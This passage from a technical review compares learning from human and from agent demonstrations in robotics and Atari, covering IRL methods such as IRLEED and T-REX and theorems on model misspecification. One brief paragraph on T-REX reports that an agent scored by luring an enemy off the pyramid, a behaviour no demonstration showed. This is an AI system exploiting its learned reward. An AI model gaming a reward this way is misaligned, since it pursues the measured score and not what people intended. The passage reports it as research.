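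Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Much Ado About Noising*, using 28 benchmarks, some of them from robomimic. When a regression policy used the same network as a flow policy, the flow policy did clearly better on only a few tasks, all of which require precision. They argue that with few demonstrations and many sensor readings, two conflicting actions almost never occur at nearly the same observation, so the network can learn to switch sharply between routes instead of averaging them.

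Pan and colleagues came close to directly comparing human and program demonstrations in one test. It used Tool Hang, the hardest task in robomimic, in which the arm assembles a stand and hangs a wrench on it. With the original human demonstrations, the flow policy succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. They then recorded new demonstrations from a trained flow policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With those, the flow policy succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%.

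They stress that a gap remains, so conflicting actions cannot be the only reason for the flow policy's advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 points with a person's demonstrations to 8 with the program's. An experimenter who used only the program's demonstrations would have correctly picked the flow policy but greatly underestimated how much that choice matters with human demonstrations.

Pan and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to refining the action in several steps and adding noise during training. They tested a simpler policy that has both features but outputs only one action per state. On the six-operator Transport data, its best version succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the flow policy. This result makes it less certain that robomimic's mixture helped on Transport because it represented several modes.

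Even a policy that can represent several strategies may fail to learn them or to stick to one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that such a policy can switch strategy halfway through a movement. It adds that predicting several actions at a time improves coordination but does not prevent averaging.

In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia and H. (2026) address the failure of diffusion policies to learn a demonstrator's mix of actions. Ordinary recordings pair each observation with one action, and a diffusion policy trained on too few of them memorises that action. Chew Chia and H. instead return the demonstrator to exactly the same state and ask for an action several times. The more often they asked, the better the policy matched the demonstrator's mix of actions. Repeating a state exactly is easy with a program, but a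 person would remember the earlier attempts and might repeat them or deliberately try something new.

*MARS Policy* (2026) aims to represent several modes only where the task requires them. On real robots, its average success rate was 16.67% higher than a flow-based method's, and it represented multiple modes at least as well.

### Expert agents against expert operators

To compare a fully trained agent with people, robomimic would have needed one that had mastered the task. The comparison would use only successful episodes, in equal numbers from both sources, end them by the same rule, and train the same program with the same settings on each set. It would also record how fast each demonstrator worked, because speed is a large part of skill.

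In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) met most of these conditions on a real robot arm. They trained agents to succeed reliably, then used the agents' episodes to fine-tune two large pretrained robot models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on episodes from expert operators, using equal numbers of successful episodes from each source. On every task, both models succeeded more often after learning from the agents than from the operators. One model needed 45 agent episodes to plug in a VGA connector every time, compared with 300 human episodes.

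Xu and colleagues also asked what made the agent's data better. They kept the situations the operators had recorded but replaced each human action with the one the agent would have taken. On a task of fitting a part into a board, this closed most of the gap. Near the hole, the agent's actions mostly pointed firmly in the right direction, while the operators' actions clustered around no movement, with a slight bias in the right direction. A learner that assumed a single fixed beta would interpret the operators' small, tentative movements as a weak preference for getting the part into the hole.

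The agents had learned to be fast, and they let go of an object as soon as it cleared the rim of a bowl. The models that copied them sometimes let go too early, and the object bounced out. The agents were also not wholly independent of people, who had corrected them during training. The researchers chose tasks that reinforcement learning can master, so the result does not extend to tasks like Transport, which robomimic's agent failed at.

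In *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's demonstrations are not automatically better than a person's. They fine-tuned the same kind of model on human data and on data from two sorts of agent, using LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. The conventional agent moved jerkily. The other, which used a diffusion policy and started by cloning some human demonstrations, moved more smoothly and consistently than people did.

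| Source of demonstrations | Average success | Success on the long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.6% | 66.0% |
| Conventional agent | 69.3% | 47.0% |
| Diffusion agent | 81.9% | 63.0% |

On average, people ranked between the two agents, which were 12.6 points apart. On the long tasks, people ranked ahead of both.

Smoothness can also come directly from the reward the experimenter writes. In *RDGen*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report that their agent's pick-and-place demonstrations were smoother than an operator's and produced a better policy. Their reward penalised the arm for standing still and for straying from a straight line. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a planned test of whether an agent's demonstrations avoid the idle stretch at the start of the paper's human recordings.

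*DATAFARM* (Sahoo, Huang and Silver, 2026) reports the clearest result in favour of human demonstrators. It compared them with a planner, which computes movements from the geometry of the scene and does not learn. The planner could solve all three tabletop tasks, but fine-tuning a pretrained robot model on its successful demonstrations raised the model's success rate only from 1.7% to 8.3%. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations raised it to 61.7%.

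The model had already been trained on a large collection of human recordings, and Sahoo and colleagues suspected that the planner's movements were too unlike them. They changed the planner to favour arm postures, paths and speeds that are common in the human data. It still solved the same tasks, and its demonstrations raised the model's success to 56.7%. The original and changed demonstrations were equally successful at the task, but their effect on the model differed almost sevenfold. The model had built-in assumptions from human data about how demonstrators move, as current robot models generally do, much as an IRL method has a formula for how demonstrators choose.

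## Atari games learned from a trained agent and from human players

When demonstrators differ in skill, a learner can try to estimate how good each one is and rely more on the better ones. Beliaev and Pedarsani designed a method called IRLEED to do this and tested it on simulated demonstrators and on people playing two Atari games. Almost all of their results measure the learned policy's return. They examined the recovered reward only in a small grid world.

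### An error and a beta for each demonstrator

IRLEED assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward, but that each perceives it slightly wrongly and acts on it more or less reliably. Demonstrator i behaves as though the reward were

rᵢ(s, a) = (θ + εᵢ) · f(s, a)

Here f lists the features of a step, θ holds the true weights, and εᵢ holds that demonstrator's errors, one for each feature. The demonstrator then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula with a personal beta:

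πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)), where Qᵢ is the soft value computed from rᵢ.

With every error at zero and every beta at 1, this is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

The learner fits all these numbers by maximum likelihood. Let dᵢ be the demonstrator's feature totals minus the totals that the current model predicts for that demonstrator. The gradients are

for θ: Σ βᵢ · dᵢ, summed over the demonstrators

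for εᵢ: βᵢ · dᵢ

for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · dᵢ

The first line gives reliable demonstrators more influence on the shared reward. Suppose a careful driver with a beta of 5 covers 2 km more motorway than the model predicts, and a careless driver with a beta of 1 covers 3 km less. The unweighted sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which would lower the learner's estimate of how much drivers like motorways. Weighting by beta gives 5 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 7, so the learner raises its estimate instead. The third line raises a demonstrator's beta when they score higher than the model predicts under the reward it attributes to them.

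The gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for the individual errors, so once each εᵢ fits its own demonstrator, every dᵢ is zero and θ stops changing, whatever its value. Suppose two drivers each have a beta of 1, and one acts as though a motorway were worth 3 while the other acts as though it were worth 1. The shared value could be 2 with errors of +1 and −1, or 0 with errors of 3 and 1. Both solutions fit the demonstrations equally well.

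Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge this problem. On the grids they let θ settle before adjusting the errors, and in the neural-network versions they penalise large errors. A penalty on squared errors would pick the shared value of 2 in the example. That is sensible if the drivers err in opposite directions, but if both undervalue motorways, their common error becomes part of the shared reward. IRLEED can therefore correct for differences between demonstrators but not for a bias they all share.

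### Why feature matching copies the average demonstrator

Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove that ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, given a mixed group of demonstrators, earns exactly their average return. The method finds a policy whose expected feature totals equal the average totals in the demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, multiplying both sides by the true weights gives

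return of the learned policy = average return of the demonstrators.

Three demonstrators who earn 100, 60 and 20 therefore produce a policy that earns 60, provided that each supplies the same number of demonstrations.

The result applies to the randomised policy that matches the features. A learner that maximises the inferred reward can do better, as with the noisy demonstrator in the near-goal and far-goal example, unless the demonstrators' errors have changed which action looks best.

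### Simulated demonstrators that fit the model

For the grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani generated the demonstrators from IRLEED's own formula. They drew the betas from a uniform distribution and the reward errors from a normal distribution centred on zero. They tested 121 combinations of noise and error size, repeating each 100 times. Each dataset had five demonstrators with 40 trajectories each. On average, IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more than maximum-entropy IRL's.

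A map of the inferred rewards in one of these grids shows that ordinary IRL overvalued a corner the demonstrators had visited too often. IRLEED removed most of that error.

This is another circular matched test, this time of a method designed for imperfect demonstrators. The simulated errors are independent and average out to zero, so they largely cancel across five demonstrators. The errors of five short-sighted people would not cancel this way, because they would share the same bias.

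The demonstrators in two simple control games were built in much the same way. The researchers took the Q values of a trained network, added those of a random network as the error, and varied the noise. In Lunar Lander, one of the two games, IRLEED earned 128% of the best demonstrator's return when the demonstrators were noisiest and least accurate, compared with 68% for IQ-Learn, the method it builds on.

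### The Atari scores

IQ-Learn trains a single network of Q values, which determines both a policy and a reward. For Atari, Beliaev and Pedarsani gave each demonstrator a beta and an additional network for the error, and added the error to the Q values instead of to the reward. They compared IRLEED with plain IQ-Learn and with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates expertise but clones behaviour instead of inferring a reward. All three learned only from recordings.

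The agent's recordings came from a trained expert, and the human ones from a public collection. Each source supplied ten games of Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, and five of Space Invaders. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Game and demonstrator | Demonstrator's average | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert, trained agent | 14,760 | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
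| Qbert, people | 17,340 | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Qbert, both | – | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |
| Space Invaders, trained agent | 1,285 | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, people | 1,801 | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| Space Invaders, both | – | 802 | 755 | 910 |

IQ-Learn scored 90% lower on Qbert and 76% lower on Space Invaders when trained on human data instead of agent data. The people had outscored the agent in both games, so low skill cannot explain the drop. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), the source of the human recordings, reports that random play earns about 162 points on Qbert and 156 on Space Invaders. Judged against that baseline, all three methods learned almost nothing from people on Space Invaders.

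IRLEED did best on the combined data, where it beat IQ-Learn by 17% on average. Adding the human games hardly changed IQ-Learn's scores but raised IRLEED's by 16% on Qbert and 18% on Space Invaders, so IRLEED seems to have learned something useful from them.

IRLEED's advantage was smaller here than the 30.3% on the grids, where the demonstrators fitted its model exactly. A drop would be expected if the grids favoured IRLEED, but the two figures come from different tasks and baselines, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the grids helped.

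### Screenshots from a web browser

Kurin and colleagues collected about 45 hours of play through a website that ran the games in a browser. They saved only the starting state and the player's inputs, and replayed these later to produce screenshots. Researchers normally train and test Atari agents in a different emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment. Beliaev and Pedarsani say the screenshots differ from the simulated games in colour and sampling rate, and attribute the poor results on human data to these differences.

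The sampling rate matters because a network estimates movement by comparing successive frames. The website recorded all 60 frames a second, while Atari agents commonly receive only every fourth frame. Four successive frames therefore cover a fifteenth of a second in the website's recordings and about a quarter of a second in the agents' input. If a network were trained at one rate and played at the other, its estimates of on-screen speeds would be off by a factor of four.

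The scores therefore cannot show how much harder people are to learn from than the agent. Only the agent's recordings matched the game in which the researchers tested the policies. Recordings of the agent made through the browser might have produced equally bad results, but the study did not test this by replaying the agent's inputs in the browser emulator. Readers also cannot check how the researchers prepared the images, because Beliaev and Pedarsani's code release, *IRLEED*, includes an implementation only for the grid world.

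The mismatch also makes the 17% harder to interpret. IRLEED's error network for the human recordings could fit the effect of the odd colours as easily as a player's mistakes, so its estimate of "expertise" may partly reflect the recording's colours.

But frame rate is probably not the whole explanation. Kurin and colleagues trained an imitation method on their own data without skipping frames. They first corrected a vertical shift of a few pixels, the only difference from the standard emulator that they had found. Although the method also received the game's rewards, it scored only 146 points on Qbert and 125 on Space Invaders, no better than random play. Training on just the top 5% of games raised the Qbert score to 545 but the Space Invaders score only to 144.

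Human reaction time may be another cause. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) put it at 250 to 300 milliseconds in *Atari-HEAD*, or more than 15 frames at full speed. In their example from Breakout, a player sees that the paddle must go left but presses the key 17 frames later. The recording pairs "left" with a screen on which the ball has already gone past, and a learner that doesn't correct for the delay will learn to move too late.

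*Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) tested a correction for reaction time, pairing each action with an earlier screen. A shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds, clearly raised the scores of policies cloned from the browser recordings on Qbert and Space Invaders, though not on every game. Slow reactions, unlike the wrong colours, come from the players, so some of the drop may be due to people.

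### Rewards from ranked games

A reward-learning method that ignores the player's actions avoids the problem of reaction time. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced such a method, called T-REX. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each screen a reward, r, so that better games have higher totals. The model of a comparison is

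P(game j is better than game i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)), where R is the sum of r over a game.

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to a choice between two games. A new agent then trains in the emulator for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward. The new agent can outperform the demonstrator because T-REX learns a reward that accounts for why some games are better than others, instead of assuming that all are nearly optimal.

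Brown and colleagues used 12 games from successive stages of an agent's training, and separately 12 games by novices from the same browser collection. They ranked both sets by true score. The results below are the best of three training runs:

| Game and demonstrator | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert, trained agent | 800 | 627 | 32,346 |
| Qbert, people | 875 | 440 | 6,869 |
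| Space Invaders, trained agent | 600 | 333 | 1,033 |
| Space Invaders, people | 470 | 290 | 1,092 |

On Space Invaders, games from people and from the agent were about equally useful, even though the human games still came from the browser. T-REX learned a policy from the novices' Qbert games that scored six times as much as IRLEED did after learning from players who averaged 17,340. T-REX had two large advantages, a ranking based on the true score and the chance to practise. Even so, human recordings that were nearly useless for copying actions offline contained enough information to learn a useful reward.

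The large gap on Qbert is weak evidence that the trained agent was a better demonstrator than the humans, because the score achieved with the agent's games was unstable. Brown and colleagues found that the reward learned from those games predicted true scores poorly. The new agent trained on that reward earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, which no demonstration showed. When they replaced the true ranking of the same 12 games with one by online workers, which was right about 76% of the time, the new agent's score doubled to 66,082.

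People can also rank less accurately than a synthetic source. On Space Invaders, replacing the true ranking with the workers' ranking barely changed the result. On Enduro, a racing game, the workers ranked only 59% of pairs correctly, and the score fell from 587 to almost zero. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) likewise reported that synthetic comparisons worked better than comparisons by people.

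T-REX also failed with human demonstrations on two maze games, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge. It had failed on a similar game, Hero, with the agent's demonstrations, so the cause may be the type of game. Atari was hard for earlier IRL methods even with synthetic experts. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) reports an adversarial method that scored some points on Enduro but did not match the expert.

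### Players recorded inside the emulator

Zhang and colleagues recorded four amateur players in the Arcade Learning Environment, so the recorded screens match those used in the test. Their dataset, Atari-HEAD, contains 117 hours of play on 20 games, including Space Invaders but not Qbert. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames a second while the player held one down. This matched each action to the right screen, and the researchers also tracked where the player was looking.

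Pausing also improved how the demonstrators played. They averaged 3,527 points on Space Invaders in 15-minute sessions and 440 on Breakout, well above most earlier human scores. With unlimited time to think, they made fewer of the rushed and inattentive mistakes that distinguish people from programs. The recordings are therefore cleaner than ordinary human play for a behavioral reason as well as a technical one.

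Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, ran T-REX on these recordings. Five of their games also appear in Brown and colleagues' tests with a trained agent:

| Game | T-REX, trained agent | T-REX, people, 30 minutes | T-REX, people, 300 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 221 | 46 | 53 |
| Enduro | 587 | 0 | 1 |
| Hero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
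| Seaquest | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,033 | 607 | 411 |

T-REX scored lower with human demonstrations than with the agent's on every game except Hero, where it failed with both, even though the images from the two sources now matched. On Space Invaders, it had also scored higher with the novices' browser recordings than with these human demonstrations. Mismatched screenshots therefore cannot be the main reason T-REX did worse with human data.

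The more likely reason is that T-REX learns from the contrast between good and bad games. The agent's 12 games came from different stages of its training, starting with clumsy ones. The Atari-HEAD players were good throughout, and 30 minutes of play is only two sessions, which gives a single ranking. Using all 300 minutes gives many more rankings but still few examples of bad play. The agent's column also reports the best of three runs, which gives it an advantage. A fair comparison would need human and agent games with a similar range of scores, recorded in the same emulator.

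The recordings contained information that plain T-REX did not use. Saran and colleagues trained the reward network to attend to where players looked. With all 300 minutes of recordings, this raised the score from 53 to 438 on Breakout and from 411 to 1,564 on Space Invaders. They tried nine strengths for this adjustment, so some of the gain may come from picking the best. Still, the players' gaze evidently helped the network identify which parts of the screen mattered.

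Copying the players' actions remained difficult. In the same study, behavioural cloning scored 275 points on Space Invaders after training on 15 minutes of human play and 244 after training on 300 minutes, both less than a tenth of the players' score. ILEED, which also clones behaviour, had scored 783 after training on five games played by a trained agent. The two programs differ in other ways, but matching the images was not enough to make human play easy to clone.

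Researchers still use trained agents as Atari demonstrators. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) takes its demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward for 10 million steps, and gives the learner only a tenth of the play from one life. Its method outscored that agent on all six games tested.

### Demonstrators who settle for good enough

IRLEED treats a demonstrator's shortcomings as noise and reward errors. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the idea that people often stop improving once a result is acceptable, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A novice who lands a spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content that it did not crash. The learner should try to be at least as good as the demonstrator in every respect, whatever the demonstrator's exact standards.

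The method needs a list of costs, such as tilt and speed, for which lower is always better. Its training objective, called subdominance, adds up the following term over all the costs:

max(0, α · (learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

With α at 0.5 and a demonstrator's cost of 4, a learner with a cost of 3 still has a shortfall of 0.5. The shortfall reaches zero when the learner's cost falls to 2, so in this case the learner has to beat the demonstrator by a margin of 2. Demonstrations the learner beats by the required margin stop affecting its training, so poor ones are ignored without any estimate of skill. The method trains a policy directly, without inferring a reward, so the experiments measure return.

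Shah, Agadakos and colleagues tested it on Lunar Lander with 100 demonstrations from a partly trained agent and 100 from non-expert players. These are the average returns:

| Learner | Trained agent's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators themselves | 113 | 173 |
| Behavioural cloning | 164 | −75 |
| Adversarial imitation | 256 | −254 |
| AIRL | −416 | −197 |
| T-REX with the list of costs | 195 | −310 |
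| Focused satisficing, practising in the game | 268 | 193 |

As in the Atari study, the people scored higher than the agent but were much harder to learn from. Adversarial imitation earned more than twice the demonstrators' return when it learned from the agent, but far less than their return when it learned from people. AIRL was the only established method that did better with people, and it did badly with both kinds of demonstrator. An experiment with synthetic demonstrations alone would have shown focused satisficing only narrowly ahead of adversarial imitation, 268 to 256, when the difference with human players was 447 points.

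The human players, however, used joysticks and a version of the game with continuous controls, so the task changed along with the demonstrator. The researchers also did little tuning, although Orsini and colleagues found on the door and hammer tasks that the best settings for adversarial imitation can change when the demonstrations come from people.

The satisficing principle alone does not explain the good result either. Four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6 with the human demonstrations. The successful version received a list of costs, including the lander's distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt, along with the information that lower was better for each. Behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and AIRL had to infer what a good landing was from the players' behaviour.

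## Ten people landing a spacecraft in a computer game

A learner may correctly infer what human players want and still imitate them badly, so its return isn't enough to judge whether it recovered their reward. Hong and colleagues used Lunar Lander to measure reward recovery with human data. They hid the landing pad's position from the learner, which had to infer it from how ten people flew. The researchers knew the position, so they could check the learner's inference.

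The researchers wanted to find out how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong. Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so learning rewards from people would look hopeless if tiny errors could ruin the inference. But work on better human models is worthwhile if the reward error shrinks along with the model error. The researchers proved a theorem in support of each possibility.

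### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Let q(a | s; θ) be the demonstrator's policy when the reward weights are θ, and P(a | s; θ) the policy that the learner assumes. The true weights are θ*, and θ̂ is the learner's maximum-likelihood estimate. According to the first theorem, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a very large error in the reward:

for any ε > 0, there is a task and a demonstrator with KL(q ‖ P) < ε for which ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is very large.

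KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. The theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles, but a choice between two paths is enough to show how such an error can arise.

A walker comes to a fork. The right-hand path leads to a lake worth 3 units to her. The left-hand path leads to a second fork, where she can take a sunny path worth θ or a shady one worth 0.02 − θ. The learner observes only her first turn. It assumes a beta of 1 and considers two possibilities, that she loves sun (θ = 3) or that she loves shade (θ = −3). If she loves sun, going left is worth 3 units and the model predicts she will do so 50% of the time. If she loves shade, going left is worth 3.02 units and the prediction is 50.5%.

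Suppose she loves sun but, out of slight habit, turns left 50.4% of the time. Her behaviour differs from the model's prediction by less than half a percentage point, a divergence of about 0.00003, but after enough walks the learner will infer that she loves shade, giving a squared error of 36. If the lake were worth 300 units and the two candidates were 300 and −300, the same habit would produce a squared error of 360,000.

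The habit causes this error only if it leans in the wrong direction. A walker who turned left 49.6% of the time would have caused none. Hong and colleagues call the harmful kind of bias adversarial, and people's quirks are not designed to mislead a learner. Still, the theorem rules out any general guarantee based only on the model being close to the person's actual behavior.

### A condition that limits the damage

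The second theorem adds a condition, that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward weights. If there is only one weight, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against that weight, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c:

d² log P(a | s; θ) / dθ² ≤ −c, and likewise for q.

Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour:

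E ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(q ‖ P)].

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions when the weights are θ. L peaks at θ̂ and curves downwards at a rate of at least c, so L(θ̂) exceeds L(θ*) by at least (c/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖². No model can predict the demonstrator better, on average, than the demonstrator's own probabilities do, so L(θ̂) can exceed L(θ*) by no more than the average of log q − log P at the true weights, which is the average divergence. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound. This version of the argument needs only the assumed model to be log-concave, which is useful because a researcher can check log-concavity for the model but not for the person.

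An example from Hong and colleagues, a preference for chocolate over vanilla ice cream, illustrates the condition. Here θ is how much more someone likes chocolate. With a beta of 1, she picks chocolate 5% of the time when θ is −3, 50% when θ is 0, and 95% when θ is 3. The probability always rises with θ, and each further unit adds less to its logarithm. Each chocolate purchase therefore raises the estimate of θ, each vanilla purchase lowers it, and a single value of θ best explains any mixture of the two.

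The bound depends heavily on c. If p is the probability of choosing chocolate, the curve has a curvature of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.045 at 95%. If θ can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and 2/c is about 44. Suppose the model predicts 57% for a person who picks chocolate half the time. The divergence is about 0.01, so the bound on the error in θ is 0.67, while the actual error is 0.28. If θ had no limits, c would be zero and the bound would be infinite. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the largest possible error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

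Hong and colleagues show on a 3-by-3 grid that the condition can fail in navigation. The walker's first turn has the same problem. The probability that she turns left falls from 95% at θ = −6 to 5% at θ = 0, then rises back to 95% at θ = 6, so a left turn is evidence for both a love of sun and a love of shade. This happens because the value of turning left is the value of the best path beyond the fork, and the best path changes with θ. It cannot happen with a single Boltzmann choice between options whose values are weighted sums of features.

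### Simulated demonstrators, then people

Hong and colleagues first tested discrete and continuous control tasks with simulated demonstrators that had an illusion of control, were short-sighted, or were still learning the task. The first two biases are among those that Chan and colleagues programmed as changes to the Bellman update. The inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour, so these biases did not act like the adversarial bias.

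This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a learner did much worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise. A strongly biased demonstrator is far from the Boltzmann model, so the bound allows a large error.

In the human test, the pad's position was the only reward parameter. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash short of the pad. A learner that assumes near-optimal flying will treat the crash site as evidence of where the player wanted to land, so its estimate of the pad's position will tend to fall short too.

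The researchers then changed the learner's model step by step, from a near-optimal policy to one that flew like the players. The error in the inferred position fell as the model became more humanlike. They see this as a hopeful sign that better models of people will lead to better inferred rewards.

### What the human test leaves open

The experiment represents "the human" with a policy cloned from the pooled games of all ten players. The divergence therefore measures how far the learner's model is from this behavioural clone, and it can reach zero even if the clone predicts every individual player badly.

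Suppose five players crash 10 metres short of the pad and the other five crash 30 metres short. A model fitted to all ten predicts an average crash 20 metres short, so a learner using it places the pad 20 metres beyond each crash site. That is 10 metres too far for the first group and 10 metres too near for the second, so the average error is zero even though the learner is wrong about every player. The model also cannot represent a player who crashes short in the first few games and then corrects for it, because the game number is not one of its inputs.

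The learner's model also moved towards the same clone that defined human behaviour. At the last step the two are identical, so the experiment becomes another matched test. The intermediate steps are more informative, since the error could have risen before it fell. But they test only one series of changes, each of which brings the model closer to the correct one, and a researcher trying to improve a theory of how people fly doesn't know in advance which changes will do that.

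A more realistic model of the pilot can make the inference worse. Suppose her misjudgement of gravity would bring her down 20 metres short of her target, but she also steers too hard, which carries her 15 metres further, so she lands 5 metres short. A learner that assumes perfect flying misplaces her target by 5 metres, while one that correctly models her idea of gravity but not her steering misplaces it by 15. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the distance between predicted and actual behaviour. That distance can grow when a model corrects only one of two errors that partly cancel.

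The position of a landing pad is also an unusually easy reward to infer. People fly towards the pad, so a lander drifting right is nearly always evidence that the pad is further to the right. Log-concavity describes this kind of relation. The learner did not have to infer how much the players cared about fuel, speed or a gentle touchdown.

However, the inference can still fail with a single unknown and a log-concave policy. The near-goal and far-goal example had both, but the learner reversed the ranking because the short-sighted demonstrator's behaviour differed so much from the model.

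In the paper's acknowledgements, the researchers thank members of their lab for the demonstrations. Ten colleagues probably differ less from one another and know more about simulated control tasks than ten people chosen at random.

### Players with a false idea of physics

If the players misjudge gravity, a learner could try to estimate what they believe about it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this with twelve people playing Lunar Lander. They assumed that a player follows the maximum-entropy model but computes Q from her own idea of the physics:

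Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

T is the probability the player assigns to each next state s′, and V is the soft value. Standard IRL sets T to the real physics and solves for the reward r. Reddy and colleagues instead gave the learner the reward and solved for T.

The players had to land at nine different sites, which gave the learner nine tasks with known rewards. With only one task, the learner could explain any action by supposing that the player expected it to lead straight to the pad. Several tasks are needed to rule this out, because the same action cannot lead straight to nine different pads.

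The players flew as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. In a slower game, the forces are smaller and the same actions would have worked better.

The researchers then used the estimate to help the players. For each key press, a program worked out where the player expected the lander to go and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

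The assistance helped the players, but that doesn't prove they had false beliefs. Players who understand gravity perfectly but react late would also do better in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues raise the possibility that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. The assistance also lowered the lander's average speed by 30%, which might help any pilot. The study compared assisted play only with unassisted play, not with another way of slowing the lander.

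The human study measured how well people landed the spacecraft with help. The test of reward recovery used only simulated demonstrators, which moved around a grid and had false beliefs about what their moves would do. Standard IRL, which assumed that they knew the true effects of their moves, failed to learn their rewards. It succeeded when it used beliefs inferred beforehand from tasks with known rewards. A method that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards.

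### How much error the theory tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked the same question as Hong and colleagues but in more general terms. Their learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly under its own assumptions. They worked out when that reward is guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst:

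| The learner assumes | Same best policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal demonstrator | The demonstrator is optimal and uses every equally good action | Never guaranteed |
| A Boltzmann demonstrator | The best actions are always the most likely ones | Nothing but beta is wrong |
| A maximum-entropy demonstrator | Some reward with the same best policies would explain the behaviour | Nothing but the weight on randomness is wrong |

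The optimal model allows for no error. Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for demonstrators who depart slightly from their assumed model, but it does not cover those who always take the best action, because it relies on randomness in the choices to identify the reward.

The Boltzmann model tolerates quite a lot of error if the learner only needs the best policy, but it can fail when the demonstrator is maximum-entropy. IRL's two standard models of a noisy demonstrator are therefore misspecified for each other. Suppose that two of the commuter's three routes share their first stretch, and that the separate route is better than the others by half a unit. A maximum-entropy demonstrator gives the shared stretch a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, because that stretch leads to two routes, and so takes it 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice would wrongly conclude that the shared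 stretch leads to the better route.

Neither guarantee holds for any of the three models if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about how actions lead to outcomes. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a nearly correct discount factor would probably yield a nearly correct set of best policies, but they left the question for later work.

Two years later, Skalse and Abate gave a more pessimistic answer in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between rewards on a scale called STARC, which removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, rescales both rewards to the same size, and then compares them. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart, which means that they are largely unrelated.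 The paper proves that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no standard kind of learner can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The proof works by moving reward from one moment to another. Suppose a commuter can drive straight to work or take a detour in two stages, and the direct road is better by 1 unit. Her reward might also include a payment of 950 for entering the detour and a charge of 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later charge counts as 950, so the two cancel out and her behaviour doesn't change. With a discount factor of 0.94, the charge counts as only 940, so the detour gains 10 units and becomes the better choice. Her behaviour at 0.95 therefore can't show whether her reward includes the payment and charge, even though they change which road is best at 0.94.

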